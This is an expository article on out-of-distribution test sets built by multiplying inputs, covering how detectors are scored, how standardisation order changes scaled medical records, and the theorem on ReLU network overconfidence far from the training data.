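# Out-of-distribution test sets made by scaling inputs, and what they show about detecting distribution shift

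## Distribution shift and how detectors of it are tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the fixed set of examples a machine-learning model learns from and the new data it receives in use. Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution over inputs and labels. Data from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Models often give confident but wrong answers on OOD data, so researchers build OOD detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs and let a person or a fallback system take over.

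Testing a detector requires OOD data, and an easy way to get it is to multiply ordinary inputs by a large number, which produces a scaled test set. The test's usefulness depends first on the kind of shift it imitates.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Suppose one hospital trains a model to predict which intensive-care patients will die, and a second hospital, whose patients are on average fifteen years older, adopts it. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, written P(X), changes but the thing to predict stays the same. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists patient group, image quality and imaging protocol among the covariates that can shift.

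Semantic shift occurs when, for example, a classifier of handwritten digits receives a picture of a shoe. Every answer it can give is wrong, because "shoe" is not one of its classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, lists MNIST (digits) against Fashion-MNIST (clothing) as one of the conventional benchmark pairs for this kind of shift.

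Definitions of covariate shift differ in what they allow to change. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also requires the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), to stay fixed. In the hospital case, an eighty-year-old with given blood results would have to face the same risk in both buildings. A scaled test set meets the first definition but often fails the second. A tester who multiplies a patient's record by ten normally keeps the old label, though a patient with those values, if one could exist, would hardly face the same risk. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes more generally that a linear transformation that moves all instances in one direction can change the relation between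 inputs and labels.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Yang and colleagues report that most work aims to detect semantic shift, since people expect an image classifier to cope with a change of style or lighting. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model should refuse any input that departs from its training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for image classifiers, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the classes. Under its formal definition, however, a distribution is OOD when its mass lies where the training distribution has practically none, and digits multiplied by a thousand meet that condition while remaining digits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to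 using a classifier's predictions to detect covariate shift, because engineers design classifiers so that harmless changes don't affect the prediction, and a detector that relies on the prediction changing works against that design.

Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data are plainly different. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. For ImageNet, they sort the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so near-OOD is harder there by construction. In text classification, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, count text from the same domain but with different classes as near-OOD, and text from another domain as far-OOD. Mukhoti and colleagues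 rightly object that there is no measure of nearness that does not depend on the model.

### What a detector computes

An OOD detector consists of a function S, which gives each input x an OOD score, and a threshold λ. The detector flags x when S(x) ≥ λ. Lowering λ catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. Almost all the design work goes into S, and the main families of detectors differ in what S computes.

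The oldest family of detectors uses softmax confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as a measure of familiarity, so a low maximum means a high OOD score. They reported that their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The probability was still useful for detection, which depends on how images are ranked, because a real digit ranked above a noise image about nine times in ten.

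Ensembles and dropout can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring disagreement between predictions. An ensemble is a group of networks, each trained from a different random start. Dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it many times with random units switched off. One measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one network is certain of "3" and another of "8", each prediction has zero entropy and their average has one bit, so the disagreement is one bit. If both networks give "3" and "8" equal probability, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because the digit is ambiguous and there is no sign that it is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that with enough training data the networks converge on the same answers, so disagreement fades on OOD inputs too.

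Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the activations f(x) of a late layer. They commonly use the Mahalanobis distance, min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), where μ_c is the average activation vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training activations vary little. The method works only if the network has learned features that separate the new inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The distance score was higher for a dog than for a training-class image in 53.7% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance, because a network can tell cats from trucks without learning features that tell cats from dogs.

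Density methods fit a model of p(x), the probability density of the inputs, and flag inputs where it is low. This sounds like the principled option. Li and colleagues give a one-line counterexample: let ID data follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD data a bell curve around 2, both of width 1. The true ID density is a worse detector than a wrong one centred far to the left. The true density falls off on both sides, so an ordinary point at −2 scores as badly as a typical OOD point at +2, whereas the wrong density falls steadily to the right, which is where the OOD data are. Of course, nobody knows in advance which side that will be. (Yang and colleagues list a further family, which compresses an input, rebuilds it and flags large errors.)

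### Scoring a detector

Take a digit classifier with a detector attached, and give it five digits and three pictures of clothing. The scores below are invented.

| OOD score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | shoe | coat | digit | digit | digit | shirt | digit | digit |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution (ID) input. With three garments as OOD inputs and five digits as ID inputs, there are 15 pairs of one garment and one digit. The shoe and the coat each score higher than all five digits, and the shirt scores higher than two, so 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 12/15 = 0.8. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the ratio of OOD to ID images.

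AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the proportion of each class in the test set. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that belong to the positive class, the one the detector is meant to catch. If clothing is the positive class, the precision at each garment, going down the list, is 1/1 at the shoe, 2/2 at the coat and 3/6 at the shirt. The average of these, a usual way to compute the area, is 0.83, where a random detector would get about 3/8, or 0.375. If the digits are the positive class and the list is read from the low end, the same scores give 0.88, against a chance level of 0.625. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text on weblogs, the AUPR with newspaper text as the positive class was 88%, only two points above the chance level of 86%.

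FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class. With so few images, that means catching all of them. If clothing is positive, the threshold must drop to 0.3 to include the shirt, which makes three of the five digits false positives, so FPR@95 is 60%. If digits are positive, the detector must accept everything up to 0.7, including one of the three garments, so FPR@95 is 33%. Figures computed under the two conventions therefore can't be compared, and both conventions are in use. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD data as positive, while Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID data as positive, as do Li and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues.

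The measures can also give conflicting results on the same data. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence separated photographs from random noise with an AUROC of 84.3% and an FPR@95 of 99.2%. Most photographs got higher confidence than the noise, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the photographs would also have accepted nearly all of the noise.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones. Reversing every score in the table would give an AUROC of 0.2. The ranking would still carry information, and anyone who knew it was reversed could flip it back. In practice nobody knows this before the shift occurs, and a flip that improves detection of one shift can worsen detection of another. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise harmful answers and attached ReAct, a detector that caps unusually high activations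 before scoring. It reached an AUROC of 85% on school mathematics problems and 39% on programming problems. Flipping the scores would raise the second figure to 61% but lower the first to 15%.

### One input or a whole batch

The word "detection" covers two tasks. All the detectors above judge one input at a time. Methods from a different literature test whether a batch of new data as a whole comes from the training distribution.

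A distribution can shift without any single input being unusual. The second hospital's patients are older, but the first surely treated some 85-year-olds too, so no single patient at the second need look unusual. Only the proportions have changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) creates a clearer case by removing images of one class from a test set. Every remaining image is ordinary, so a detector would be wrong to flag any of them individually, even though the batch has shifted.

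Rabanser and colleagues' best method ran the original and new images through a trained classifier and compared the softmax outputs, one class at a time, with a standard statistical test for whether two samples share a distribution. Across their simulated shifts, it detected the shift in 19% of cases with 10 new images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. Detecting large shifts took far fewer images than detecting small ones. With enough data, such a test also detects harmless differences. For example, MNIST's training and test sets are supposed to be a random split, but they found a clear shift between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which did not harm the classifier. They state that their method cannot decide whether any given sample is OOD. Conversely, a detector's success at flagging single inputs is no evidence that it will notice a change across a population,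 such as patients getting older.

### What a test set stands for

Any input outside the training distribution counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), so the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, as Mukhoti and colleagues note. Testers therefore use a particular dataset as a proxy for the rest. Mukhoti and colleagues call the usual choices relatively arbitrary, with no guarantee that performance on them carries over to real use.

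A proxy needs predictive validity, a term from psychological testing for how well results on one test predict results in the situation the test stands for. An entrance exam has predictive validity if high scorers go on to do well in the course. A similar question arises for accuracy under shift. Researchers use the term effective robustness for a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy without shift would predict.

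Direct evidence of predictive validity is hard to get because it requires data from the real situation, which the proxy was meant to replace. Mukhoti and colleagues generated artificial OOD images and found that models that did better on them also did better on the standard benchmarks, which are themselves proxies. They acknowledge that applying this result to real-world performance assumes that the standard benchmarks reflect it. Tuning can further weaken the link between benchmark and real-world performance. Liang and colleagues set their detector's parameters separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. Such images would not be available for an unexpected shift. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, but Zhang and colleagues later required tuning images to come from different classes than the test images, to avoid overoptimistic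 results.

A test can also be informative mainly in one direction. Suppose a detector is equally likely to be good or bad in real use. If 99% of good detectors and 80% of bad ones pass an easy test, a pass raises the probability that the detector is good to only about 55%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%. If 40% of good detectors and 2% of bad ones pass a hard test, a pass raises the probability to 95%, while a failure lowers it to only 38%.

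Far-OOD tests seem to be easy. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate shift almost perfectly. It also found that the leading detectors relied on such shift, and that they did well on far-OOD data but much worse on harder sets. Passing a test that such a simple model can pass shows little about a detector. The conclusion that failing an easy test is damning depended on the 99% in the example, and it is an empirical claim. A detector might, for example, miss inputs of a size that never occurs in practice and still catch everything that does.

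### The numbers a network receives

Whether an input is large depends on its units, and networks seldom receive raw values. An image file stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually divides them by 255 to put them in the interval [0,1]. Makers of synthetic OOD images have often kept to that interval. Liang and colleagues drew the pixel values of their noise images from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clipped them to [0,1]. The resulting images are meaningless, but every pixel value is within the valid range. Multiplying an image by 100 pushes its values far outside that range. The same thing happens by accident when someone forgets to divide by 255, which leaves every pixel value 255 times too large.

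Medical records mix features with different units, such as age, heart rate and blood values, so each feature is usually standardised by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. If the patients in the training data have a mean age of 60 with a standard deviation of 15, an age of 90 enters the network as 2. Standardisation sets no upper limit, and it keeps using the training mean and standard deviation after the data have changed. If patients at a second hospital are fifteen years older on average, their standardised ages will centre on 1 instead of 0. A typing error that turns 90 into 900 would give 56. A tester who wants to imitate that error has to multiply before standardisation, because multiplying the standardised 2 by ten gives only 20.

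## How test inputs are scaled

### Multiplying a whole input

The simplest way to make a scaled test set is to multiply every pixel value in a test image x by a scaling factor α and give the result, αx, to the network. At α = 10, pixel values of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0, 2 and 8. The ratios between values stay the same, so a seven still has the shape of a seven. The input norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) is multiplied by α. As α increases, the image moves away from the all-zero image along the straight line that passes through the original image. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, use this line to define "far-away" confidence as the value that a classifier's confidence in tx approaches as the multiplier t grows without limit.

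In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) plotted a network's confidence in ordinary test images as they increased the scaling factor. They used two-class problems, each made from the two classes that were hardest for a classifier to tell apart, and they wanted confidence to fall towards 50%, the level of a pure guess. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), they repeated the experiment with more classes, scaling 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of a hundred kinds of object). A pure guess has a confidence of 10% among ten classes and 1% among a hundred.

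The scaled images are copies of ordinary test images, so the two sets differ only in scale. When the scaling factor α is 1, the sets are identical and a detector's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Any departure from 0.5 at a larger α must therefore come from the scaling.

### Scaling a different dataset

Giving a classifier raw pixel values, without the usual division by 255, is the same as scaling the whole image with α = 255. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) used this as a test they called "out-of-domain" in *Posterior Network*. They trained classifiers on images in the range [0,1], then gave them the raw pixel values of images from other datasets. The digit classifier received Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the CIFAR-10 classifier received house numbers. Charpentier and colleagues argued that a model should easily detect data so far from its training data,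 but reported that detection was surprisingly hard for many of the methods they compared.

This test mixes two shifts, because clothing differs from digits and the values are also 255 times too large. Separating the two takes four test sets, with digits and clothing each at the right scale and the wrong one. Charpentier and colleagues used three of these. They tested clothing at both scales, which shows how much difference the wrong scale makes when the content is already unfamiliar. They did not test digits at the wrong scale, which is what the digit classifier would receive in practice if an engineer forgot to divide by 255.

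In *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018) also scaled only data that were already OOD. They trained on digits and multiplied the pixels of the OOD sets by 5. The OOD sets contained letters, characters from many alphabets, black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of random noise.

They explained that they multiplied the OOD pixels because an ordinary network already scored above 90% on the unscaled benchmark, which left little room for a better method to improve on it, and because they had noticed that the ordinary network did worse on the multiplied pixels. They checked this by varying the factor on two sets of digit images. Picking a factor this way is reasonable for separating methods, but it gives no reason to think that a factor of 5 is common in practice, and it biases the comparison against the ordinary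 network, whose weakness guided the choice. Unlike with scaled copies, the detector already separates letters from digits at a factor of 1, so the AUROC starts well above 0.5, and changing the factor can lower it as well as raise it.

### Scaling random noise

A third kind of test set is made by scaling noise instead of real images. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues generated 2,000 images of uniform noise, in which every pixel is a random value from the valid range, and multiplied them by 100 for the two-class problems and by 2,000 for the problems with more classes. If the valid range is [0,1], the second set has pixel values from 0 to 2,000. They acknowledged that the results are no longer images, but defended them as a way to test methods for problems where inputs have no upper limit.

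That is a fair defence for a paper whose main result is a theorem about inputs that grow without limit. However, the paper compares ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, which treat the network's weights as uncertain and average over many plausible settings of them. The researchers tuned the Bayesian networks, but not the ordinary ones, to be confident on ordinary images and unsure on uniform noise, by adjusting a parameter that controls how uncertain the weights are. This was the same kind of noise as in the test, but unscaled. Some of the Bayesian advantage on scaled noise may therefore come from the tuning, although the theorem gives a separate reason to expect an advantage at large scaling factors.

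### Scaling one feature of a record

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) scaled one feature of a patient record at a time. A record's features come from different sources, so multiplying the whole record by ten would be odd. Their models used a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, which covers one hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covers many hospitals across the United States.

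1. Train a model on ordinary records.
2. Pick one feature at random and multiply it by a factor F = 10 for every patient in the test set, leaving the other features alone.
3. Compute the model's uncertainty about the altered records and about the originals, and work out the AUROC.
4. Start again from the original test set with a different feature, until 100 features have had a turn, and average the 100 AUROCs.
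5. Do all of this again with F = 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

Ulmer and colleagues expected the average to rise with the factor, and for most of the models it fell.

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) adopted the method for a larger benchmark, with factors up to 1,000. They say they averaged over 100 features to keep the choice of feature from driving the result. The average does achieve that, but it can hide differences between features that would matter to a hospital buying a detector. An average AUROC of 0.5 could mean that the detector doesn't respond to scaling in any feature. It could also mean that the detector identifies every altered record for half of the features and ranks every altered record as more familiar than the originals for the other half.

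Ulmer and colleagues built their features from 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. For each variable they computed six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of measurements) over seven stretches of the 48 hours, which gives 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 features. The scaling procedure multiplies only one of these, so it can produce a patient whose mean heart rate over the 48 hours is 800 but whose maximum is 110. A faulty monitor could not produce this record, because a monitor that reported every heart rate ten times too high would raise the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation tenfold in all seven stretches. That would change 28 features and leave the skewness and number of measurements the same. Multiplying a single feature looks more like a bug in the software that computes the statistics. Such an error is probably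 harder to detect than the monitor fault, because only one of the model's inputs looks wrong, but a simple rule that the mean can't exceed the maximum would catch many of these records without any machine learning.

### Before or after standardisation

A tester can multiply a feature before or after standardising it, and the choice matters as much for a whole test set as it did for the mistyped age. The patients below are invented. Suppose the training data have a mean heart rate of 80 with a standard deviation of 16, and a mean temperature of 37.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8. One patient in five is on a ventilator, so ventilator use, coded as 0 or 1, has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The scaling factor is 10.

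| Patient | Feature | Recorded value | Standardised, no scaling | Scaled before standardising | Scaled after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heart rate | 80 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| B | Heart rate | 84 | 0.25 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| C | Heart rate | 120 | 2.5 | 70 | 25 |
| A | Temperature | 37.0 | 0 | 416.25 | 0 |
| C | Temperature | 38.6 | 2 | 436.25 | 20 |
| A | Ventilator | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5 |
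| C | Ventilator | 1 | 2 | 24.5 | 20 |

Scaling before standardisation moves every patient's heart rate and temperature far outside the normal range, including those of patient A, who is average on both. Scaling afterwards leaves patient A's heart rate and temperature unchanged, because their standardised values are zero, and leaves B's heart rate at a value that an ordinary patient could have. If a feature follows a bell curve, about 16% of patients are still within two standard deviations of the mean after their standardised values are multiplied by ten. No detector could or should flag those patients based on that feature alone.

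The relation between the two orders is simple. If z is the standardised value, μ the training mean and σ the training standard deviation, then scaling afterwards gives Fz, and scaling beforehand gives

(Fx − μ)/σ = Fz + (F − 1)μ/σ.

The extra term is the same for every patient and depends on μ/σ, the ratio of the feature's mean to its standard deviation. A tenfold scaling adds 45 for heart rate, where μ/σ is 5, and 416.25 for temperature, where μ/σ is 46.25. If a feature's mean is close to zero, as it may be for a skewness, the term is small and the order of scaling and standardizing hardly matters.

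A scaling factor is therefore a poor measure of how severe a shift is. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe increasing the factor as gradually turning near-OOD data into far-OOD data. This is reasonable if the inputs are scaled after standardisation. If they are scaled before it, a factor of ten puts the average patient's temperature more than 400 standard deviations from the mean, which is already far-OOD.

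The order also changes the direction of the shift. Multiplying raw heart rates raises every patient's value, whereas multiplying standardised ones lowers the values of patients with below-average rates, to levels that would convert back to a negative heart rate. Ulmer and colleagues standardised their features, but in describing the test they do not say whether they did so before or after scaling. They also filled in missing measurements with the mean, which standardisation turns into zero, so scaling afterwards would leave the filled-in values unchanged.

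Images have the same problem. Many pipelines divide pixels by 255 and then standardise them. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a black pixel becomes −2 and a white one becomes 2. If the division is skipped, the white pixel becomes 1,018 and the black one stays at −2. If the standardised image is multiplied by 255, the white pixel becomes 510 and the black one −510. An image of a digit is mostly black background, so skipping the division changes a small part of the image, while multiplying after standardisation changes nearly all of it.

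### Zeros, limits and small factors

The ventilator rows show how scaling affects a binary feature. Scaling before standardisation leaves patients coded 0 unchanged and gives the others a 10 in a field that can only hold 0 or 1. Four in five patients are not on a ventilator, so four-fifths of the "altered" records are identical to the originals. Even a detector that caught every genuine alteration would then have an AUROC of only about 0.6, the weighted average of 1 on a fifth of the records and roughly 0.5 on the rest. A low average AUROC across features may partly reflect features like this one. Scaling after standardisation changes the values for both groups, but to values that no recording error could produce.

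Clipping can undo a scaling. If software limits pixels to [0,1] after a tester has multiplied them by 5, every pixel that started above 0.2 becomes pure white. The network then receives a high-contrast digit, which is unusual but well within the valid range. Saving the scaled image in an ordinary 8-bit file has a similar effect, since the file can't hold a value above 255. Hospitals can likewise set limits that reject a heart rate of 800 before any model receives it. Scaled test sets therefore represent pipelines that have no such limits, and the many whose limits are loose. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled their tabular data to [0,1] using the smallest and largest training values, and pointed out that even unaltered test records can fall outside that range.

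Testers mostly use factors above 1, but the same recipes can be used with factors below 1. An image multiplied by a factor close to zero goes almost black, and at zero all images become identical, so any detector must give them all the same score. Dividing by 255 twice, an easy mistake, corresponds to a factor of 1/255. For records, the result again depends on whether scaling comes before or after standardisation. Shrinking a raw value towards zero moves its standardised value towards −μ/σ, which is −5 for the heart rate above and about −46 for the temperature. Shrinking a standardised value moves it towards zero, so every patient comes to look like the average one, and a detector would be correct to score the scaled patients as more typical than the real ones.

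### Whether the true label survives

A digit image keeps its label when multiplied by any positive factor, because software that adjusts the display to the range of the data would show the same picture. Noise images have no correct label at any scale.

Whether a patient's label remains valid after a feature is multiplied depends on what the new value represents. A recording error, such as an extra zero in the database, leaves the label valid because it doesn't change the patient's chance of dying. But if the value represents a real patient with an extreme measurement, the label is usually no longer valid, because the risk changes too. Ulmer and colleagues allow both readings, saying the test simulates "extreme or possibly corrupted feature values". The ambiguity doesn't affect their test, which measures only whether uncertainty separates altered records from originals and doesn't use the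 labels. Anyone using the same test set to measure accuracy could report how well a model handles recording errors, but would need new labels to measure accuracy on real patients with extreme values.

### The faults that scaling imitates

Wrong units are the most obvious real fault of this kind, and they usually multiply the value by a fixed factor. A blood glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre is 99 milligrams per decilitre, a factor of 18. Staff may enter the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes as 0.21 or as 21, a factor of 100. Blood pressure in millimetres of mercury is 7.5 times the figure in kilopascals. Converting temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 32 as well as multiplying (37 °C is 98.6 °F), so no single factor describes it. Unit errors arise before standardisation and would normally affect every statistic computed from the variable.

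Skipping a normalisation step, such as division by 255, or doing it incorrectly affects the whole input. An image with 16 bits per colour has values up to 65,535, so dividing it by 255 as if it had 8 bits leaves values of up to 257 where the network expects at most 1. Errors in a sensor's gain, which is how strongly it amplifies its signal, are probably much smaller. A camera with its gain set to twice the correct value gives α = 2, except in pixels that reach the sensor's maximum value.

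Typing errors and sensor faults also differ in how many inputs they affect. A typing error corrupts one record, while a wrong unit or a missing line of code can corrupt every record from a given day onwards. Ulmer and colleagues scale a feature across the entire test set. The number of affected records makes no difference to a detector that judges one record at a time, but it matters a lot to a method that compares whole batches. A test set scaled this way would not show how such a method handles a single error.

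There is little evidence that these faults occur at the sizes used in the tests. Ulmer and colleagues list machine error, human error and the scaling of a device among the reasons a model may meet unfamiliar data, but they describe no case of a value being ten or ten thousand times too large. The factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 look like round numbers chosen to cover a wide range, and the factors of 5, 100 and 2,000 on images have no stated link to any fault. Only the factor of 255 in the out-of-domain test corresponds to a specific mistake. A more realistic test could use factors from a table of unit conversions, apply them to raw values, and recompute every statistic that depends on those values.

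### Other ways to alter test data

Scaling a picture combines a brightness change, which adds the same amount to every pixel, with a contrast change, which stretches pixels away from their average. Take two pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.6, whose average is 0.4. Doubling the contrast gives 0 and 0.8, and then adding 0.4 to both gives 0.4 and 1.2, the same result as scaling by 2. The main practical difference between scaling and everyday brightness and contrast changes is the size of the change. Charpentier and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 models on a public set of corrupted photographs, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Those corruptions imitate low-quality pictures, whereas scaling by 255 pushes pixel values far beyond the range used in pictures.

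Added noise and rotation leave the overall size of the input closer to normal than scaling does. Noise changes each pixel by a different random amount, so it damages the pattern that scaling preserves. Rotation moves pixels but keeps their values, apart from the corners and some smoothing. It can also change the label, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension*, Kristiadi and colleagues used rotated digits and the corrupted photographs to check their method on milder shifts than large scaling factors produce.

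For tuning, the same paper used "smoothed noise", made by randomly shuffling the pixels of real images, blurring the result and rescaling the contrast. Shuffling is nearly the opposite of scaling because it keeps every pixel value, and therefore the input norm, but destroys the arrangement that made the image recognizable. A detector that responds only to the norm would miss shuffled images but could easily catch scaled ones, so running both tests would reveal more than either alone.

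Generated images, such as those Mukhoti and colleagues made, can show new content at normal brightness, which scaling cannot do. But the tester has to train a generator or use an existing one, then check that its images are OOD. Scaling takes one line of code, and the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much.

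## Why networks can grow more confident as inputs are scaled up

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for almost every starting image, a ReLU network's confidence in a single class tends to 100% as the scaling factor grows. This is a problem for a very common type of network, because a classifier's confidence ought to fall to the level of a guess when a tester multiplies an image by 100.

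### Networks as flat pieces

A ReLU network alternates two steps. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Each hidden unit then applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

For example, a network might have one input x, hidden units h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 3 − x), and output 2h₁ + h₂. Below x = 1, only h₂ is on, and the output is 3 − x. Between 1 and 3, both units are on, and the output is x + 1. Above 3, only h₁ is on, and the output is 2x − 2. The graph has three straight pieces, and the last continues to infinity with a slope of 2.

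Larger networks have the same structure in more dimensions. Each of N hidden units is either on or off, so there are at most 2ᴺ patterns. Each pattern that occurs defines a flat-sided region of inputs, and within that region the network computes a single affine function, Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of offsets. The network as a whole is therefore called piecewise affine. Hein and colleagues' definition also covers networks with convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

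The proof uses the facts that there are finitely many of these regions and that each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies when V has no two identical rows in any region. Then, for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1 as the scaling factor α grows without limit.

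1. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from zero. The line can't keep entering new regions, because there are finitely many, and it can't return to a region it has left, because regions are convex. Beyond some α it therefore stays in one unbounded region.
2. In that region the logits are V(αx) + a, so the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), where v_k is the row of V for class k. The gap changes linearly with α.
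3. For almost every x, one class has a larger value of v_k·x than any other. Its lead over each other class grows without limit while the offsets stay fixed, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). If the gap is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly in the third step.

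Hein and colleagues call the condition on V very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. The condition fails in any region where every unit of some hidden layer is off, because the output there is constant. If such a region extends to infinity, the network's confidence stays fixed along some directions. Hein and colleagues add that nobody knows how to train a network so that this happens everywhere.

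The theorem predicts how a detector based on softmax confidence performs on scaled copies of ordinary images. The originals all have confidence below 1, while the confidence of the copies tends to 1 as the scaling factor grows. Beyond some factor, the detector therefore ranks every copy as more familiar than every original, and its AUROC is 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17, so very confident originals tie with the copies and the AUROC can be slightly above 0.

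Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, as Liang and colleagues' detector does, only shifts the rise in confidence to larger α. With a constant of 10, the network in the example reaches a confidence of 0.993 at α = 100 instead of α = 10. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, which seems too strong. The conclusion holds for the softmax probabilities, but the logits keep growing with α, so a detector that flagged unusually large logits could catch the scaled images.

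### How large the factor must be

The theorem puts no limit on how large α may have to be before confidence is high. If the gap grows by only 0.001 for each unit of α, the network's confidence on an image at 255 times its normal scale is still only 56%.

Confidence can also fall before it rises. Suppose the logit of class A exceeds that of class B by 3.5 − 0.5α. The network has 95% confidence in A at α = 1, is evenly split at α = 7, and has 99.3% confidence in B at α = 17. A tester who tried only α = 7 would see low confidence and conclude that the network handles scaling well.

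Valid images can't be scaled up far. If pixels must lie in [0,1], an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be scaled by a factor of at most 1.25, and an image with even one white pixel can't be scaled up at all. Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply directly to such bounded inputs. The theorem becomes relevant when a pipeline lets larger values through, as when someone forgets to divide by 255.

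Another proposed remedy, for images within the valid range, is to train the network to give equal probability to every class on noise images and on the nearby variations that make it most confident. This changes the network's weights but not its architecture, so the theorem still applies, and the network will become overconfident somewhere outside the valid range.

Values in patient records have no such natural upper limit, though software may impose one. The theorem applies to these records whether the tester scales them before or after standardisation, because standardisation is affine and can be treated as part of the network's first layer.

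### Scaling one feature, and using several networks

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to multiplying a single feature by a factor F, as in the tests on intensive-care records. The input then moves along a straight line parallel to one axis, so it also eventually stays in one region as F grows. There, the logit of class c changes by v_cd·x_d for each unit increase in F, where x_d is the feature's original value and v_cd is the entry of V for that class and feature.

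Ulmer and Cinà assume that V has no zero entries in the final region, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. They prove that the predicted probabilities then stop changing. If no two classes have the same entry of V for the scaled feature, the probability of one class also tends to 1.

Their main theorem covers ensembles and dropout. Each network in an ensemble divides the inputs into its own regions, but the line ends in one region of each, so every member's prediction converges and so does anything computed from those predictions. They prove this for four measures of uncertainty:

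- the largest averaged softmax probability;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy-based disagreement between networks, which they call approximate mutual information.

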